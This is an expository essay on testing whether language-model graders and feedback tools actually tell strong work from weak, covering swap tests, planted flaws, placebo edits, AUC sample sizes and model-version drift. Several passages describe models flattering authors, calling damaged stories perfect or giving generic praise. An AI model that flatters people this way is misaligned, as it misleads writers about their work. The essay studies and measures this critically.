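GPT-4 clearly wasn't writing the same review every time, but the test doesn't show whether its reviews differed in judgment or only in topic. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2025) explains that the swapped papers came from the same journal and broad category, or from the same year of the conference. Two biology papers in one journal may have almost nothing in common. At ICLR, where all the papers are about machine learning, the overlap with another paper's review was nine times as high as in the *Nature* journals.

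Even a well-masked matching test shows only that a comment depends on the work, not that the comment assesses the work's quality. A neutral summary of each essay would be easy to match to its essay without judging quality. Some automatic measures have a similar problem. *FeedEval* (2026) measures specificity by combining the share of comment sentences that refer to the essay with the share of essay sentences they cover. Feedback that quoted every essay sentence and added "good" after each would therefore get a perfect specificity score.

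### The swap test

In the swap test, some authors get comments on their own work and others get comments on another work on the same topic, without knowing which. Both groups rate the comments. If the average rating is 4.3 for comments on the author's own work and 4.2 for comments on someone else's, the high ratings are little evidence that the comments depend on the work. In Forer's class there could be no difference, since every student had the same sketch.

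Psychologists have run similar tests with personality profiles. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1979 study in which students tried to tell their real profile from an inverted one, with every score reversed. Final-year and graduate students could do this reliably. Second-year students couldn't in the first experiment, which had only 17 of them, but could in a second. They were better at recognizing their intellectual strengths and weaknesses than their personal characteristics, which is encouraging for a similar test of comments about essays.

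A 1984 study suggests that the wording of the question matters here too. Students rated generic feedback as more accurate than their real test results, but less specific to them. If a swap test asks only about accuracy, vague comments may score higher than precise ones.

Praise can also distort the result. Someone who wrote a weak essay may prefer the comments on a strong one, and a model that flatters authors would get high ratings from both groups. Swapping comments between works with similar marks reduces this problem. Authors could also rate each sentence separately, since Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than ratings of individual statements. Some authors will reject a correct criticism because they don't understand it, so a few experts who have read the works should rate the comments too.

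### Specific comments can miss the main fault

Language models can usually write about the work in front of them, but finding what is most wrong with it is harder. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 326 short stories and three damaged copies of each. One copy had two sentences swapped, one had a sentence missing, and one had been machine-translated into German and back ten times. Eight models commented on the stories, and people rated a sample of the comments from 0 to 1.

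| Question about the comments | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Are they specific to this story? | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Would following them improve it? | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Would they fix its biggest problem? | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Would they fix the planted damage? | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Across all the models, comments were more likely to address the damage from translation (0.58) than a missing sentence (0.37) or swapped sentences (0.38). A reader can spot awkward wording in a single sentence but has to follow the whole story to notice the other two faults. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better on stories this short.

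The prompts also told the models to call a story perfect if it had no problems, so we can check whether praise depends on quality. The figures below are approximate, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Original stories called perfect | Damaged stories called perfect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 4% |
| Bloomz 7B | 31% | 32% |

Bloomz, a small open model, praised damaged stories as often as undamaged ones. GPT-4 praised undamaged stories more often than damaged ones, but it still called a fifth of the damaged stories perfect. Some of those may have been fine, since removing a sentence doesn't always spoil a story, and people often disagreed about whether a story was perfect.

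Generic criticism remains common in some models' reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched model reviews of 50 ICLR papers for stock phrases, such as requests for a comparison with more recent work or for more analysis of hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). A Llama model used each phrase in reviewing 9 to 37 of the 50 papers, and a GPT model used each for at most 8. No phrase appeared in more than 14 of 192 human reviews. Some of these requests may have been justified, because many papers lack a hyperparameter analysis.

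A generic criticism also seems more specific when it happens to be true. *MARG* (2024), a study of automatic paper reviews, gives the example of a comment saying that a paper compares its method with only one alternative and should add more. If the paper has only one comparison, the reviewer seems to have read it carefully. Among accurate comments in that study, people rated 57% of the specific ones as good, compared with 19% of the others. But they rated 97% of comments with a major inaccuracy as bad, so a specific comment is of little use if it is wrong.

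### Do authors revise better?

If comments improve the next draft, it may not matter much whether they pass a matching test. However, several large studies measure how often people revise, and a revision isn't necessarily an improvement. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), a randomized experiment, AI feedback on research manuscripts raised the number of revised versions within a month by 12.55%. Few authors revised, so this amounts to about one extra version for every 200 papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), conference reviewers randomly chosen to receive a model's comments on their reviews were about 17 percentage points more likely to update those reviews than other reviewers were.

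*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) followed 283 Estonian students through 13 short reflective essays. The students asked a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, for comments on each essay, then wrote what they thought of them. GPT-5.4 rated 99% of the comments as specific to the essay, but students found only 57% helpful. The share who said they had received usable suggestions fell from 67% on the first essay to 43% on the last. A revised prompt that asked for more concrete comments reduced complaints about generic advice, but that alone wasn't enough to make the comments seem helpful.

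Students who found the comments helpful didn't write a deeper essay the next time. This is weak evidence that the comments had no effect, because the next essay was on a different lecture, 94% of essays were at the same level of depth, and students could get full marks without going deeper. A text detector also classified 28% of the essays as probably AI-generated.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports a randomized trial in a large undergraduate course in which feedback produced with AI help led to better revisions. Because human graders took part, the result may not apply to a chatbot's comments alone.

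A student's draft may improve after feedback even if the comments weren't about that draft, because any comment may prompt the student to reread it and fix problems the comment didn't mention. A swap test could check this by giving some students comments on their own drafts and others comments written for someone else's. Both groups would then revise, and experts would compare the new drafts without knowing who got which comments. If both groups improve equally, the benefit came from revising or from advice that suits any draft.

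### Does feedback for learners need to separate anyone?

A teacher might object that a low AUC in the reading-back test is not a failure, because feedback is meant to help each student improve, and ranking students can get in the way of that. Two essays of very different quality might need the same advice, and a good teacher may decide not to tell a beginner how far behind they are.

The objection holds for ranking. If comments deliberately avoid a verdict, readers shouldn't be able to infer one, so the test is unsuitable. But the comments still have to identify the faults a draft has. Youden's J can measure this for a single criticism if we treat it as a flag, like those from the code reviewers.

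Suppose 10 of 20 students ignore the evidence against their thesis in their essays. A model tells nine of them to address opposing evidence, but it gives the same advice to eight of the ten students who already did. J, the difference between the two rates, is only 0.9 − 0.8, or 0.1. Nine students got good advice, but a printed checklist would have given it to all ten, and eight others may now spend time trying to fix a problem their essays don't have.

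Reference letters that praise all of a candidate's qualities equally have a similar fault, because they don't help anyone decide what to work on. A student with limited time needs to know which problem to fix first, which a checklist doesn't show.

A model that always suggests changes may serve students with good drafts worst. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, the models usually suggested changes even to undamaged stories. When people rated whether the suggestions would improve the story, the average was 0.63 for undamaged stories and 0.77 for stories damaged by translation.

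## How should a test of discrimination be designed and run?

The simplest test is to have a judge score a good, a mediocre and a poor piece of work, and check whether the scores put them in that order. Smith, McColgan-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond reliability*, did this with human raters. They filmed three short scenes, scripted to show a good, a mediocre and a poor performance, in which the same actor played a trainee pharmacist helping treat a seriously ill patient. After half an hour of training, 22 pharmacists rated 14 skills in each scene from 1 to 5.

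All nine experienced raters ranked the performances correctly, but only five also met the study's other standards. Three agreed poorly with an expert's ratings. A fourth rated every skill in the poor performance as poor, although the script included some acceptable behavior. A rater can therefore rank performances correctly and still give unhelpful sub-scores, so a test should check both the ranking and the sub-scores.

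This was an easy test of ranking, because the differences in quality were large and someone guessing would order three items correctly one time in six. Each scene also had a different patient, so the raters may have responded partly to the case. A test of a language model can use hundreds of works, smaller differences and stricter controls, because the model's scores cost very little.

### What is the feedback for?

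A test should use the kind of work the model will judge. Suppose a history department wants a language model to flag weak first-year essays so that tutors can meet the students who wrote them. The test should use ordinary first-year essays on the department's own questions. If the department wants the model to help choose a prize winner, the test should use mostly good essays. If students want the model to tell them whether a revision helped, the test should use pairs of drafts of the same essay.

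The essays shouldn't cover a wider range of quality than the model will be given in use, because a wider range would inflate the results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that the agreement it found between people and models applies only to its 300 samples, which were chosen to cover a wide range of scores.

The department should also decide in advance what result would be good enough. It might want the model to catch 80% of the weak essays while flagging at most 20% of the others. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, meeting that target requires an AUC of about 0.88. A model with an AUC of 0.75 would catch only about 54% of the weak essays at the same false alarm rate.

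### Where do the strong and weak works come from?

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Three historians mark every essay | Slow, and may share the model's biases |
| Known groups | First-year and final-year essays | The groups differ in more than quality |
| Planted flaws | A good essay and a copy with a contradiction added | May be unlike students' real mistakes |
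| Later outcomes | Whether the student passes next year's course | Late, and depends on much besides the essay |

An expert panel is the best main criterion for essays because it can assess their overall quality. The experts should mark independently, without seeing the model's scores. If any two experts' marks correlate at 0.60, the average of three has a reliability of 0.82. The drawback is time, since three experts spending 15 minutes each per essay need 300 hours in total to mark 400 essays.

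Known groups cost much less, but final-year essays are probably longer than first-year ones and have more footnotes, so a model might tell the groups apart without assessing the argument. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to predict which of two texts a data set labels as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The programs were right on 55% to 67% of pairs in four public collections. In another collection, whose labels depended on how its makers had produced each text, the programs were right on 99.6%. A judge could get nearly every pair in that collection right without assessing the content.

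Matching the groups on length is difficult. RewardBench, one of the public collections, tried to stop models from scoring well by favoring long answers, so it limited the length of the preferred ones. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer is now right in 59.7% of pairs. A better approach is to choose pairs so that the stronger essay is longer about half the time. The department can treat polish the same way, or correct the spelling in every essay if spelling doesn't matter for the decision.

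Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the essay, but a student can fail next year's course for many unrelated reasons. Also, if tutors help the flagged students and those students then pass, correct flags will look like false alarms. To avoid this, the department would have to record the model's scores for a year without using them.

### Planted flaws and placebo edits

Planting a flaw avoids many of these problems, because the original and the copy share an author, a topic and nearly every sentence. The department could take 40 good essays and make three copies of each, with one flaw per copy:

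- a minor flaw, such as a wrong date for a secondary event
- a moderate flaw, such as a main claim without its evidence
- a grave flaw, such as a conclusion that contradicts the argument

Many more levels would probably add little. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of errors in model answers, rates their severity on a nine-level scale, but only six levels could be reliably distinguished in its pilot study with a human rater.

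*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes a test that used seven copies of a project on earthquake data, each with a different planted error. Several language models graded every copy three times. The unchanged project got 95% on average. The only error that lowered the mark substantially was fabricated data, where a script generated random numbers and presented them as official measurements. A cross-reference to a missing table perhaps shouldn't lower the mark much, but another copy stated the wrong main finding in its headline, and its mark didn't fall substantially either. This was only one project, so the result may not be typical.

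A score can also change by chance, or because a model responds to any change in the text. To measure the effect of chance, the department should submit some essays twice without changing them. To measure the response to any change, it also needs placebo edits that should leave the assessed quality the same, like the surface changes in Dycke and Gurevych's test of automatic reviewers.

People should decide which edits affect quality, because if a model decides, the test may only measure whether two models agree. Chen and colleagues gave three annotators 478 pairs of sentences without saying which sentence in each pair had been edited. The annotators judged whether one sentence claimed more than the evidence supported.

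This check removed about half of the placebo edits, including every edit of two kinds. One kind padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim even though they look harmless. The other kind added detail, and the annotators disagreed about whether that changed the sentence's meaning.

Chen and colleagues then tested seven language models on the edits that remained. They set each model's threshold for a change of verdict so that at least 90% of placebo edits had no effect. On average, the models kept the same verdict for 94.5% of the placebo edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim too strong. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56.1% of those edits. The models detected a stronger quantifier, such as "all" in place of "some", about 45% of the time, and the removal of a hedge only 21% of the time.

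Neither percentage means much without the other, just as a code reviewer's hit rate means little without its false alarm rate.

The rule for accepting a placebo edit should also be strict. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of image editing, people compared an edited image with a cosmetically altered copy and said whether the alteration affected how well the editing task had been done. The researchers accepted alterations that received a "no" or a "slightly". For essays, accepting only "no" would be safer, because a slight change in quality could be as large as a minor planted flaw.

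A planted flaw can test comments as well as scores. *FLAWS* (2025) inserted errors into scientific papers and asked models to quote the faulty passages. A model succeeded if any of its quotations matched the inserted error. This rule favors models that quote more of the paper, so the department should limit the number of quotations, for example to three per essay.

### Are planted flaws too artificial?

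A judge could catch every planted flaw and still be poor at separating strong real essays from weak ones. A good essay with one planted contradiction is still mostly good, while a naturally weak essay may be vague throughout. An inserted sentence may also stand out because its style is different. Some weaknesses, such as a lack of originality, are hard to plant at all.

This objection holds for good results, but bad results are harder to dismiss. If experts easily see that a conclusion contradicts the argument but the model's score doesn't change, the model has failed to detect a flaw it should detect, even if few students make that mistake.

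Evidence from another kind of test suggests that results on specially built sets can be misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of several models score 48 selected research proposals, a quarter of them clean and a quarter flawed, and a larger pool of ordinary ones. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the selected set but by only 0.11 on the ordinary proposals. The selected set instead understated the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which was 0.45 on that set and 0.73 on the ordinary proposals. These figures concern severity rather than discrimination, and the flaws were real ones that reviewers had found, but the results are still a reason not to rely on selected cases alone.

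The department can make planted flaws more realistic by using mistakes that students have made. If a student corrected an error after a tutor's comment, the department can put the error back into the final draft. Programmers can do the same with a bug they have fixed. It also helps to ask a few people to guess from style alone which copy contains the edit. If they can tell, the edit needs rewriting. The main test should still use unaltered essays marked by a panel, and planted flaws can help explain what the model misses.

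### Running the test

1. Remove names, course levels, old grades and anything else that identifies the author.
2. Write the prompt and choose the scale before looking at any results, using a separate set of essays for trial runs.
3. Put all the essays and edited copies in random order.
4. Start a new conversation for each one.
5. Score everything at least twice.
6. If the judge compares essays in pairs, ask in both orders.
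7. Save every reply, and count the replies that contain no usable score.

Authorship matters because irrelevant labels can affect a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached such labels to two texts by the same model, and most of the judges' verdicts shifted noticeably toward the text the label favored.

Scoring each essay in a new conversation prevents one essay from affecting the score of the next. This is especially important for planted flaws, because a model that sees the original essay and the flawed copy together can find the flaw by comparing them. Random order still matters, because if the strong essays go first and the provider updates the model halfway through, any resulting change in scores will look like a difference in quality.

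Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders remains necessary with stronger models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges they tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the order of the two answers.

The same study shows why it is worth saving the judges' replies. In one experiment, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, which seemed to raise accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. But when the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. Because the researchers hadn't kept the replies, they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

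### What should the judge beat?

The first comparison is with a scorer that only counts words. If longer essays are usually better, this scorer might reach an AUC of 0.70. A language model with an AUC of 0.75 would then be only slightly better than a word count at separating strong essays from weak ones.

Researchers who test automatic scoring of translations use a similar control. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes three "sentinel" scorers from a 2024 competition, each given only part of the information it needed. One received the original text but not the translation, so it had to give every translation of a sentence the same score. A fair test should rank such a scorer low.

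*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites a finding that pooling results across different texts can make the comparison unfair. The test should therefore compare only essays on the same question, then average the results across questions.

The other comparison is with the human ceiling. An expert from outside the panel marks the same essays, and the department calculates the same statistics for that expert as for the model. In Yang and colleagues' study, the best judge's kappa was 0.753 on one data set, where people reached 0.920, and 0.620 on another, where people reached 0.562. Only the second result reached the human ceiling, even though its kappa was lower.

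### How many essays are enough?

The usual formula for the uncertainty of an AUC comes from Hanley and McNeil. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a medical study, gives it as

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

with Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

A is the expected AUC, n₁ is the number of strong works and n₀ is the number of weak ones. Q₁ estimates the chance that two random strong works both score above one random weak work. Q₂ estimates the chance that one random strong work scores above two random weak ones. The formula includes Q₁ and Q₂ because the pairs aren't independent. For example, 50 strong and 50 weak essays make 2,500 pairs, but one unusual essay affects 50 of them.

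For an AUC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. With 50 essays in each group,

variance = (0.1875 + 49 × 0.0375 + 49 × 0.0804) / 2,500 = 0.0024

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.049, and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side.

| Strong works | Weak works | Expected AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.75 | ±0.10 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.75 | ±0.05 |
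| 41 | 152 | 0.75 | ±0.09 |
| 79 | 79 | 0.90 | ±0.05 |

With 50 essays in each group, a result of 0.75 is compatible with a true AUC from about 0.65 to 0.85. Using four times as many essays halves the width of that interval. The row with 41 and 152 is the medical study's own example. Its groups are so unequal that its 193 patients give hardly more precision than 100 evenly divided essays. The last row, from *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, shows that a very good judge can be tested with a smaller sample.

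Comparing essays only within each question barely reduces precision. With 50 strong and 50 weak essays on each of four questions, the average AUC has an interval of ±0.05, the same as with 200 strong and 200 weak essays on one question.

Showing that the model beats a word count takes more essays. The same review gives a formula for comparing two AUCs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.65 and 0.75, the department would need about 226 strong and 226 weak essays if it tested the two scorers on separate sets. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) note in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* that the correlation between the tests also matters. If both scorers mark the same essays and their AUC estimates correlate at 0.5, the department needs roughly half as many essays.

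Hanley and McNeil's formula is accurate enough for planning. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a method that uses the full results and found close agreement on 40 data sets, except where one group was very small. For the final result, the department can randomly resample the essays many times and see how much the AUC varies. It should treat an essay and its edited copies as one unit, because three flawed copies of one essay are less informative than three different essays. Scoring the same essay three times also doesn't increase the sample size.

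### A sample result

Suppose the department tests a model on 400 essays, 100 on each of four questions, and a panel has marked each essay out of 10. The figures in the next two tables are invented. The first table covers pairs of essays on the same question and counts ties as half, as the AUC does.

| Gap in panel marks | Model right | Tied | Model wrong | Model's accuracy | Word count's accuracy | Another expert's accuracy |
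|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points or more | 92% | 6% | 2% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 3 to 4.9 points | 66% | 24% | 10% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 1 to 2.9 points | 30% | 46% | 24% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The second table shows how the scores of good essays changed when the department edited them.

| Change to the essay | Scored lower | Scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 7% |
| Placebo edit | 8% | 9% |
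| Minor flaw | 9% | 8% |
| Moderate flaw | 17% | 6% |
| Grave flaw | 71% | 2% |

This model reliably separates very good essays from very bad ones and usually responds to a serious flaw. On pairs of similar quality it does no better than a word count, and it responds to minor flaws no differently than to placebo edits. The department could use it to find the very weakest essays, but shouldn't use it to award a prize or to tell students whether a small revision has helped.

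If the three groups of pairs were equally large, the model's overall accuracy would be 0.75. That figure alone would not show where the model does well and where it does poorly. A test limited to the best and worst essays would give an accuracy of 0.95.

Real judges also do worse on close pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) had six models compare 200 school essays in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-5.4 mini chose the same essay both times in 84% of the pairs that were furthest apart in quality, but in only 62% of the closest pairs.

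Brocai and Becker argue that critics overstate the importance of errors on close pairs, since these errors do little damage to a ranking of the whole class. In their simulation, every judge agreed with people 60% of the time, but the judges whose errors fell on pairs far apart in quality recovered the ranking much less accurately than the others. This is a good reason to look at the top row of the table first. Errors on close pairs still matter to someone choosing between two finalists, or two drafts of one essay, because that person has only a close pair to judge.

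The share of ties shows whether a model failed to separate two items or preferred the worse one. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of search results, every model was right at least 85% of the time when it preferred one passage, but the models often declared a tie between a good passage and a bad one. A wrong choice is worse than a tie because it gives the user no reason to look again.

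### How many human marks can a model save?

Suppose the department now wants to know what share of this year's essays deserve to pass. It could have the model judge every essay and have experts mark a small random sample. The average difference between the two on that sample then gives a correction for the model's overall pass rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many expert marks this can save. Even if the model judges an unlimited number of essays,

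largest share of expert marks saved = ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the experts'. At a correlation of 0.50, 75 expert marks with the model's help are as good as 100 without it. If pass-or-fail verdicts correlated as well as the best model's scores did on the English essays in Sunkavalli's audit (0.51 to 0.69), the saving would be 26% to 48%.

Dorner and colleagues focused mainly on using one AI model to evaluate another. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the other model's answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so experts still have to label at least half as many answers as before. In their experiments, the judge usually reduced expert labeling by less than half, and the reduction exceeded half only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. It could also exceed half when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

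A judge that often agrees with experts doesn't necessarily reduce the number of expert marks needed. Suppose 90% of essays deserve to pass, and a judge passes 90% at random. Its verdicts agree with the experts' 82% of the time and its overall pass rate is right, but the correlation between its verdicts and theirs is zero. The department would need as many expert marks as it would without the judge, because it couldn't know that the pass rate was right without checking.

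The formula doesn't reduce the number of marks needed for the test of discrimination itself. That test compares the model with the criterion on each essay, so the panel has to mark every essay. Using another language model as the panel would only show whether the two models agree.

Some popular benchmarks rely on a model's verdicts in this way, including Arena-Hard Auto, which ranks chatbots by having a language model judge their answers to 500 difficult questions. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four model judges to rate these answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and to give an overall verdict. The ratings should explain most of the variation in the verdict, but they left 26% of it unexplained for GPT-4o mini and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

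The ratings on most of the criteria also correlated with one another at above 0.93. Good answers may be better in every respect, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the judges failed to tell the qualities apart. Comparing it with the correlation between experts' ratings of the same qualities would help to show whether they did. The benchmark then converts the verdicts into ratings like those used in chess. Feuer and colleagues found that the resulting ranking looked almost perfectly stable, which hid the inconsistency in the verdicts. A test report should therefore include the original verdicts as well as any ranking based on them.

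### When the model changes

A test result applies to one version of a model with one prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to detect changes in a judge, simulates such changes in two ways, by substituting a smaller model and by giving the same model a stricter prompt. The department should repeat its test on the same essays whenever the model or the prompt changes. If the scores on those essays have moved, the judge has changed, whereas a shift only in the scores on new essays may reflect a change in the students' work.

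An update can leave a model's scores with little discrimination even when its comments still look normal. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2, the new version gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, so 86% of all pairs were tied. Its explanations were still specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones. Rewording the prompt recovered some of the spread in its scores. The other two updates in the main study made the models better at separating clean proposals from flawed ones.

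Zhang and Yang suggest checking three things in order, which takes about 200 model calls.

| Question | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model stopped distinguishing? | Over half the works get one score, or clean and flawed works differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations | Don't use the new version |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than each version's repeated rankings do | Score everything again, or keep the old version |
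| Has only the level changed? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of works at the cutoff | Recalibrate |

The thresholds are provisional because the researchers chose them after seeing much of their data. A fair judge would also fail the first threshold if most of the works deserved the same mark, so the department should compare the model's scores with the panel's before rejecting the model.

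A small set can also give a poor estimate of how large a change is. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed at the cutoff on 12.5% of the selected proposals but on 33% of a larger, ordinary set. In Sunkavalli's audit, scoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of five changes in severity. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays. A fall in AUC from 0.75 to 0.70 may be harder to detect even with 400 essays, although scoring the same essays both times helps.

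The department should score the whole set twice with the current version and save the results, because the provider may withdraw that version before anyone can compare it with the next. It should also keep the essays and panel marks off the internet. If a later model was trained on them, it may do better only because it memorized the marks.
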